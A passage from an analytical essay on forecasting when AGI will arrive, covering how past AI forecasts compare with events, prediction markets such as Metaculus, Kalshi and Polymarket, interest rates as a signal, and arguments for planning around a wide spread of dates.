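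Todd's account mostly agrees with the closer sources but differs in some details. Todd reports a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% at the end of 2025, while the institute recorded 33%. The institute used only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven points. Both scores are far above what the experts expected for a year later. Todd also writes that by April, AI had reached the three hours that most people expected on METR's measure. METR's published figure, from May, had passed the public's median forecast of three hours but not yet the experts' 3.4 or the superforecasters' 3.5. With more than seven months of the year left, those forecasts still looked too low.

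FrontierMath also provides the best example of an accurate forecast. In Epoch AI's account, the respondents' median forecast for one year ahead was almost exactly correct. They expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026. Unless the two surveys counted scores differently, the forecasts depended a good deal on who was making them. Epoch AI's respondents also did well on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, but their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

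The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. OpenAI's September result, which Todd cites, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion and still awaited formal validation. But by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so 2054 looks far too late even if that proof has a gap. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. Opinion also varied widely around the median. In a 2025 LEAP survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

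Forecasters did better on the economy, which most expected to change little. Todd agreed, writing that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared. Todd may have been too optimistic only about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

It can be unclear whether a forecast event has happened. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' own score on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which developed the test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work,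 disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It objected to the human baseline and reported that AI had not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admitted that the sample was small.

### How *AI 2027* has compared with events

Many readers thought *AI 2027* was absurdly aggressive when it came out in April 2025. By Todd's account, events have since moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

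At that pace, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between July 2027 and February 2028. But a constant pace is a poor assumption for the later chapters, in which AI speeds up its own development. If this feedback is as strong as in the scenario, a small early delay postpones the acceleration but matters less once it starts. So far, we can check only the early part of the scenario, which mostly extended existing trends. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the later part.

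### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of these forecasters never had to answer each other's arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to change that with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then debated online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants could earn money for persuading others.

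The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the final median probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, with the widest disagreement over AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

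The groups also disagreed about dates. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, reports their forecasts of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while AI experts gave 9% and 46%, though only five AI experts answered.

The format may partly explain the stalemate. In comments under the announcement, participants complained that written threads were poorly suited to such complicated arguments, and one said they had often waited more than a week for replies. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The sample was also unusual, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

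By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
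|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the four results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

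The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

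The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their views about risk by 2100. The best short-range forecasters included both worriers and sceptics, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use short-range accuracy to pick the right long-range forecaster. Part of the reason may be that the two camps made similar short-range forecasts, and outcomes that both camps predicted can't show which is right about later decades. A comment under the announcement quotes the tournament report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 short-run indicators between those most and least concerned about AI.

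### From slow benchmark forecasts to an earlier AGI

There is a fair case that people who keep underestimating AI on questions that can be checked may also be underestimating how soon AGI will arrive. The errors run in the same direction over several years and across several groups. They extend to forecasts about company revenue and open mathematical problems, for which there is no answer key that a model could have memorised. A forecaster's low guess for next year's benchmark score and late date for AGI may also come from the same belief about how fast AI improves, in which case evidence against the guess is also evidence against the date.

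But we can't tell from past forecasts how large the correction should be. In December 2024, AI researchers expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a major mathematical problem. It seems to have taken about two, which would make their estimate about 15 times too long. After joining LEAP in August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% about five times as fast. Forecasts by Epoch AI's respondents on the same test needed no correction. The LEAP experts' median forecast puts AGI 24 years away, and dividing that by 15, 5 or 1 gives dates from about 2028 to 2050.

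The direction of the correction also depends on whose forecast it is. Events have run somewhat behind *AI 2027*, so the same reasoning would push its original dates later. Some people have already corrected themselves. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts from the end of 2025, after giving more weight to the faster recent trend. Moving those newer forecasts earlier again would count the same evidence twice.

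The choice of questions also affects which errors are visible. When people forecast the year of an event, the forecasts that are too late are found out first. The 2054 forecast already looks wrong in 2026, but a forecast of 2035 that is 20 years too early will look plausible until 2035. Questions about a fixed date, such as what a score will be at the end of 2025, avoid this bias, and one-year forecasts on such questions were the most accurate in the table.

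Results are quite different for other sets of questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the researchers' predictions "just right" overall. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of the most prominent public predictions, had graded five by August, four of them as misses. One miss was Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect within six months tends to take six to 18 months, so a prediction the ledger counts as a miss may just come true late.

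Even a fair sample of benchmarks would be an uncertain guide to general ability. Sarma and colleagues describe how developers optimize for a test once it becomes prominent, and how its questions leak into training data. In one study, GPT-4 guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen them before. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the forecasting error may also come from the percentage scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who make this mistake will guess too low when scores are in the middle of the range, even if AI is improving at a steady rate.

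The objection about leaked answers does not apply to the open mathematical problems, since they had no known answers. They are still weaker evidence about work whose results are hard to check.

Forecasters expected AI capabilities to improve more slowly than they did, but their GDP forecasts were about right, and they expected faster progress than occurred in climate technologies that depend on building physical plant. Someone whose definition of AGI includes wide use should therefore not shorten their estimate of how long adoption will take just because AI test scores rose faster than forecast. Small economic effects so far do not rule out large ones later.

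If forecasters have repeatedly predicted dates that were too late, a planner can reasonably shift their current forecasts somewhat earlier, and should shift them more for research and software milestones than for economic change. We still don't know how well skill on short-run questions carries over to forecasting AGI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises the same problem for AI systems that make forecasts: they now match top humans on traditional questions, but researchers don't yet know how much their accuracy falls on other kinds.

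### RAND's ranking of the signals

Since the scores don't show whom to trust about AGI, Sarma and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence instead. They rate each kind by how consistent and independent it is, and warn that a high rating does not mean it predicts dates accurately.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | Necessary for more capable AI, but not sufficient |
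| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Movement of forecasts toward earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters may be a biased sample |
| Continuation of scaling laws, which link computing power and data to performance | Medium | A change in methods or tests could break the pattern |
| Predictions of a specific year | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a long way |
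| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree about how AI will spread |

Some of the high ratings look generous. Large technology companies have been spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, whereas the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. Spending that much is a serious bet, but the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly because they are afraid of losing to a competitor. The movement toward earlier dates is also less independent than it looks, because forecasters read each other and react to the same new models. The ranking still supports giving more weight to the direction in which forecasts are moving than to any particular year. The low rating for economic forecasts is fair even though most forecasters have been right about GDP so far,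 because they only had to predict that not much would change.

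## Reading prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Expert surveys come out every few months at best, while forecasting platforms and prediction markets update whenever somebody changes a forecast or makes a trade, so people often quote their numbers as the current odds on AGI. The best-known platforms are Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket. Their "AGI" questions cover quite different events, and a planner has to adjust almost all of the numbers before using them.

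### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus participants enter forecasts rather than place bets. Each gives a probability or, when the question is about a date, a curve of probabilities across dates, and can revise it at any time. The site combines these entries into a Community Prediction. For dates, it averages the curves and displays the median and the range that holds the middle half of the probability. The average gives much more weight to recent entries, so the number of forecasters on an old question overstates how many people substantially affect the current prediction.

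Metaculus bases scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so forecasters score best on average by entering what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely but enters 90% scores about 0.25 points more than by entering 70% if it happens and about 1.1 less if it doesn't, which lowers their expected score. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the scoring also encourages people to return and update their forecasts. Judging by a comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the crowd still does less well than the site's Pro Forecasters, who are top professionals.

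Metaculus's main AGI question comes from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a single unified system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio files with it and try hard to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware;
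- average at least 90% on the MMLU knowledge test, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

The question stays open until December 2199. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2060 will wait 34 years for a score, and so has much less incentive to be accurate than on a question that closes next month.

The median fell unevenly from about 2070 in 2020 to the early 2030s. Metaculus showed April 2030 in February 2025 and October 2033 that October. By 15 March 2026 the date had moved earlier, to September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares researchers and groups who have repeatedly forecast similar events. Several of them, including Kokotajlo and Amodei, moved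 their forecasts later during 2025, and all who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The March Metaculus figure predates this year's best AI results in mathematics.

A second Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires an AI system to pass an easier Turing test, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and quickly learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In December 2024 the median forecast was October 2026, and by October 2025 it was August 2027, 22 months ahead both times. AI improved a great deal over those ten months, so the delay probably has more to do with the question's conditions than with the technology. The Turing test follows the rules of a contest that is no longer held, and somebody has to show one system meeting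 all four conditions before the question can resolve.

### Play money on Manifold

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and the person who wrote it usually decides how it resolves. Users trade "yes" and "no" shares with play money, written Ṁ. An automated market maker always offers a price for "yes", which it raises after each purchase of "yes" and lowers after each purchase of "no". In principle, trading stops when nobody thinks the price is wrong enough to be worth correcting.

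A single trader can move the price in a Manifold market a long way. In *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one bet of Ṁ500 lowered the probability from 23% to 15%. That was half of the Ṁ1,000 the site was offering new users to start with.

Manifold also has a play-money copy of Barnett's question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In April 2026, it gave an expected date of 2036, based on 23 traders. That is about four years later than the Metaculus figure, but Manifold's figure is a mean and Metaculus's is a median. A small chance of arrival in the 2080s makes the mean much later but hardly changes the median, so the two groups may disagree less than it seems.

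### How a price becomes a probability on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a "no" share does the reverse. Together the two pay $1, so if "yes" trades at 14 cents, "no" should trade at about 86. A trader who thinks the event is 20% likely expects to make six cents on each "yes" share bought at 14, and will keep buying until the price rises or they run out of money. Polymarket therefore describes a 14-cent price on *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* as a 14% chance. Traders can also sell their shares before the outcome is known.

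Prediction markets have a gap between buying and selling prices. In November 2026, on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, "yes" shares in a valuation of $1.50–1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and "no" shares cost 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents, and the page showed the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3, 65.5%, as the probability. A reader should treat the price on a question like this as a range of about six percentage points.

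The main AGI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi depend on an announcement by OpenAI, not on a test of what AI can do. Polymarket's pays out if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by 31 December 2026. Official information from OpenAI is the main evidence, though a consensus of credible reporting also counts. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet, where users can trade Kalshi's contracts, showed 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030 in spring 2026. The differences between these figures give 11% for 2027 and 18% for 2028 and 2029 together, leaving 56% for later or never.

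These are forecasts of what OpenAI will say. It could announce AGI early to impress investors, or build it and keep quiet for legal or commercial reasons. Another company could also get there first. There is a dispute over whether Greg Brockman's declaration of AGI at the GPT-6 Astra launch counts as the company announcing that it has created AGI. That dispute is about wording, so a trader who predicted the technology perfectly could still lose money.

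Some traders may also know the answer in advance. The Information reported that AI companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Insider trading can make a price more accurate, but it gives outsiders a good reason not to trade.

| Platform | Event | Latest reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including assembly of a model car | Median September 2032 (March 2026); about 1,800 forecasters | Longterm Wiki |
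| Metaculus | One system passes four easier tests | Median August 2027 (October 2025); about 1,700 forecasters | Barnett |
| Manifold | Copy of the harder Metaculus question | Mean 2036 (April 2026); 23 traders | Manifold |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (spring 2026) | Solflare |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | 14%; 504 traders and $78,000 traded by June 2026 | Polymarket, Struct |

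### Why long-dated prices are hard to read

A trader who buys a share gives up the interest the money would have earned elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if AGI has arrived by then, and a safe investment earns 4% a year. At that rate, about 58 cents invested in 2026 would grow to a dollar by 2040. A trader who thinks AGI is 60% likely by 2040 will therefore pay at most 60% of 58 cents for "yes", or about 35 cents, and at most 40% of 58 cents for "no", or about 23 cents.

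A trader who would pay at most 35 cents for "yes" and 23 cents for "no" does better to leave her money where it is when "yes" costs between 35 and 77 cents, so her opinion has no effect on the market in that range. If "yes" costs 50 cents, for example, "no" also costs about 50, and both are too expensive for her. "No" falls to 23 cents only when "yes" reaches 77.

It also takes a large disagreement to get two people to bet with each other. The buyer of "yes" and the buyer of "no" together put up the whole dollar that the winner receives. If both plan to hold until 2040, each can expect to beat 4% a year only if their probabilities differ by at least 73 percentage points. Someone at 95% could bet with someone at 20%, but not with someone at 25%. People may still buy in the hope of selling at a higher price, but then they are betting on what other traders will think.

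If the platform pays the same 4% on open positions, the trader gives up no interest by waiting. She will then buy "yes" below 60 cents and "no" below 40, and the price can settle near what traders believe. Kalshi has paid interest on positions, and Polymarket has done so on some long-dated questions. If the rate is lower than traders could get elsewhere, part of the gap between the price and their beliefs remains.

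Shorter contracts are affected less, since the discount over six months at 4% is only about 2%. In spring 2026, a trader who earned no interest would have had no reason to trade Kalshi's 44-cent contract on an announcement before 2030 if she thought the chance was between about 35% and 51%. That range is still useful, but a reader would learn almost nothing from a 44-cent price on the 2040 contract.

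### Other distortions

Paying interest does not help if money loses its value. A "yes" share pays out only once AGI exists, and by then people may be dead or so rich that another dollar makes no difference. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that when two assets pay out at the same time, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which money still matters. Suppose a third of the trader's 60% consists of futures in which nobody can use the dollar. That leaves 40% for futures in which "yes" pays something useful and 40% for "no", so she values both shares at 23 cents. In a market of traders like her, the relative prices would imply a 50% chance of AGI, although all of them think it is 60% likely.

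Narrow criteria can make a forecast date too early or too late. A system could meet Barnett's conditions and still be unable to hold down a job. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of something like this at 76%, though only seven people had traded and the question's creator will decide the answer. AI could also take over most research before anyone gets a robot to build the model Ferrari, so the question would resolve too late to be useful.

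A market's resolution criterion can be much narrower than the event a reader cares about. In December 2025, Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5%. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. The market resolves to "yes" only if the first valid proof comes from OpenAI, so traders who bet on "no" were right. But anyone who read the 5% as the chance that any AI would prove the hypothesis would have been misled.

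Thin trading makes prices even less reliable. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, showed $9,139 of liquidity in the 2026 AGI contract in June, so a few thousand dollars could have moved the price noticeably. The equivalent contract for 2025 attracted more interest, with 1,000 people trading $358,000, and its "yes" shares ended at a tenth of a cent. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

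Participants in prediction markets and forecasting platforms are self-selected. Those who choose to forecast AI probably follow it more closely than most people, and they may share the same sources and enthusiasms. Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was in the early 2030s at about the time that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for a different definition. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, but nobody knows how much comes from differences between the two groups of forecasters.

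### Interest rates as a forecast of AGI

The government bond market avoids these problems with size because investors trade enormous sums in it. Many of them are not AI enthusiasts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if these investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high.

People generally prefer to spread their spending over their lives, so anyone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Anyone who expects to be dead in 20 years also has little reason to save. In both cases, fewer people want to lend, and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. The prospect of AI making everyone rich therefore raises rates, as does the prospect of AI killing everyone, which helps forecasters who don't know which outcome to expect.

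Economists summarise the logic in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the annual risk of death, g is consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and m is negligible, the rate is 3%. A later paper by the same economists, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines aligned transformative AI as technology that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. At 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the annual risk of extinction were 10%, the rate would be 13%.

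In "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates", Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher long-term real rates were followed by higher growth. They acknowledge that the raw correlations are only suggestive because the data points overlap, but tests using changes in growth expectations gave the same result. They prefer bonds to shares because AI's effect on share prices is ambiguous. AI might increase profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would wipe them out.

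In 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Chow and colleagues suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not reflected in interest rates.

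Low interest rates are better evidence against near-certain early AGI than against a substantial chance of it. Suppose a 30-year bond yields 2% after inflation, and investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that its final payment will be worthless to them, through extinction or extreme abundance. The bond loses a fifth of its value, but over 30 years that raises the yield only to about 2.8%. Even a 50% chance raises it only to about 4.4%. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could hide the rise of less than one percentage point in the 20% case. A planner's 20% estimate for early arrival is therefore broadly consistent with low bond yields.

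Critics also dispute the direction of the effect. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy a cure for ageing in 2045, people have a reason to save for it, and rates could fall as AGI approaches. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more too. People who expect a catastrophe may not borrow heavily, since they will have to repay the debt if they are wrong.

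Evidence since 2025 has made the picture more confusing. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved earlier. News that AGI was closer was therefore associated with lower rates, while the simple argument implies that rates should rise.

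An earlier version of the study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with a flat "No". In the July 2026 version, the economists conclude instead that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, because releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. Both readings fit falling yields. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. But 30 such releases would take about 1.5 points off expected growth, which is most of a rich country's normal growth, so it seems more likely that the model is missing something.

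Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible explanations. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe assets, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The bond manager PIMCO also thinks AI could lower real rates over the medium term, through cautious saving and better public finances, even if it raises growth later. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right.

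Corporate spending is a more bullish signal. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer high expected economic growth from this spending, with wide uncertainty. But the spending reflects the expectations of a few firms' managers and backers, and a firm can justify a data centre without expecting AGI. For now, planners cannot infer AGI's arrival date from either bonds or investment, and low interest rates are a poor reason to plan only for the 2040s.

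### What planners can use

Changes in a forecast are often more informative than its level. If a question is too narrow or its forecasters are too excitable, the same fault affects both last year's forecast and this year's, so comparing them removes some of the error. The comparison needs identical criteria and more than a few months of data, since Metaculus's main AGI date moved later and then earlier within 13 months. It also helps to check whether forecasts on other sites moved the same way. FutureSearch warns that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next update. A planner who confidently expects the median to keep moving earlier should already be using an earlier date.

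Markets work best for events a few months away. The interest problem almost disappears, the criteria can be precise, more people trade, and the result soon shows who was right. A planner could follow questions that parts of the plan depend on, such as a model's score on a particular test, an AI company's revenue or the passage of a law. These forecasts also need correcting, because forecasters have tended to expect AI milestones too late. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year.

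Planners would gain most from conditional questions, which are about how likely an outcome is if another event happens. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. One conditional market could estimate the chance of AGI before 2035 if the United States requires licences for the largest training runs, and another could estimate it without such a law. Each market refunds its traders if its condition isn't met. Alexander blames these refunds, and the greater appeal of sports betting, for the scarcity of such markets.

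Even a heavily traded conditional market can mislead, because signs that AGI is close can make the condition itself more likely. For example, Congress might pass a licensing law because AGI looked close. The market conditional on the law would then show earlier dates than the market conditional on no law, even if licensing delayed AGI by several years. A planner who took the difference to be the law's effect would wrongly conclude that licensing speeds up AGI.

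AI forecasters can answer conditional questions without anyone betting. They could also split each case by other facts, such as how capable the best model was when the vote took place, and compare futures that differ only in the law. Nobody yet knows how well this works. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Until those results are available, planners can use conditional forecasts to find out which assumptions matter, but should not treat the differences as measured effects of policy.

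Finally, Metaculus publishes the spread of its forecasts, which most people leave out when they quote the median. In February 2025 the median for Barnett's question was April 2030, but the middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038. That left a one-in-four chance of arrival after April 2038, including 1.7% after 2199. Later that year the median moved to October 2033, still well inside the old range. A plan built for the whole range already allowed for that change, unlike one built around April 2030.

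## Replacing the median with a spread of dates

A median splits a forecast's probability in half but doesn't show how far either half extends. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which had a median of 2030, shows how relying on the median alone can mislead a planner.

Suppose that in January 2026 a foundation was considering a five-year research programme. The programme would finish in January 2031, so a planner who treated the 2030 median as a deadline would reject it. But Kokotajlo gave a 37% chance that the AI would arrive after January 2033, so the programme had at least a 37% chance of finishing in time. The same planner would worry too little about a safeguard that takes three years to build. It would be ready in January 2029, well before the median, but Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that the AI would arrive first.

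Those percentages come from Ord's division of the forecast by US presidential term. Preparing for the next term, where the median falls, is not a compromise between preparing for the others, because circumstances could differ so much from term to term. Ord expects that if transformative AI arrived in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would be much the same as now. By 2035, he writes in Forethought, a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading companies, export controls may have led China to build a strong chip industry of its own, and unemployment may be in double digits.

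Single dates also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Someone who warns that AI could transform the world within a few years may have the same distribution in mind as someone who thinks 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord says both statements are true of his own distribution. The title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) caused so much confusion that, seven months after publication, the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

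### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord thinks forecasters should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution of dates. A forecaster who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that hardly any of the intelligent, well-informed people who disagree see the question more clearly, even though among equals the other person is right about half the time. These experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

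Many forecasters give broad distributions. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that combining the three would be a reasonable approach for a planner.

Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126.

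Even an expert who admits uncertainty usually gives a forecast that is too narrow to plan on. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and the other half from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, the panel's combined forecast is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's.

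The weak point in Ord's argument is the assumption that the experts are equals. In a reply to the essay, one forecaster gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five, and said that deferring to other experts made little difference to this view. Some people have much better information than others. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't use it. But it also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Better access justifies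 giving someone more weight, but in this case it did not produce a narrow forecast.

Experts' errors are also correlated. As Todd found, almost everyone expected AI to progress too slowly over the past 18 months. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions but leaves the ones people share. For N forecasts whose errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ with each other, the average is only as accurate as this number of independent forecasts:

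N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors in 100 forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the forecasts are about as informative as two independent ones, so agreement among the experts would be weak evidence that they were right. This is a reason to make the distribution broader than the experts' answers suggest, and perhaps to shift it to correct for their past errors.

Deference can also hide evidence. In August, Kokotajlo estimated how fast the speed-up from AI coding tools was growing. Anthropic's employee surveys implied that the amount by which the speed-up factor exceeded 1 was doubling about every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project explains that he used five months partly because he was deferring to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In his simple calculation, a doubling time of 3.6 months would have put the Automated Coder 15 months away instead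 of 21. Anyone who averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore counts part of Lifland's opinion twice and underweights some of Kokotajlo's evidence. The forecaster who replied to Ord tries to avoid this by publishing numbers close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone. Planners could ask every forecaster for two forecasts, one with deference and one without.

These objections affect how much weight each expert should get, but they don't justify the narrow forecast. Even someone who thinks the insiders are right has to allow that they may all be making the same mistake.

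### Do the events of 2026 justify a narrower distribution?

Ord wrote before this year's most striking evidence appeared. In August, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the probability Kokotajlo gave to AI outperforming top experts by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues put that probability at 35–65%, and METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

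Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors*, now works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the study's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic crosses the threshold when AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

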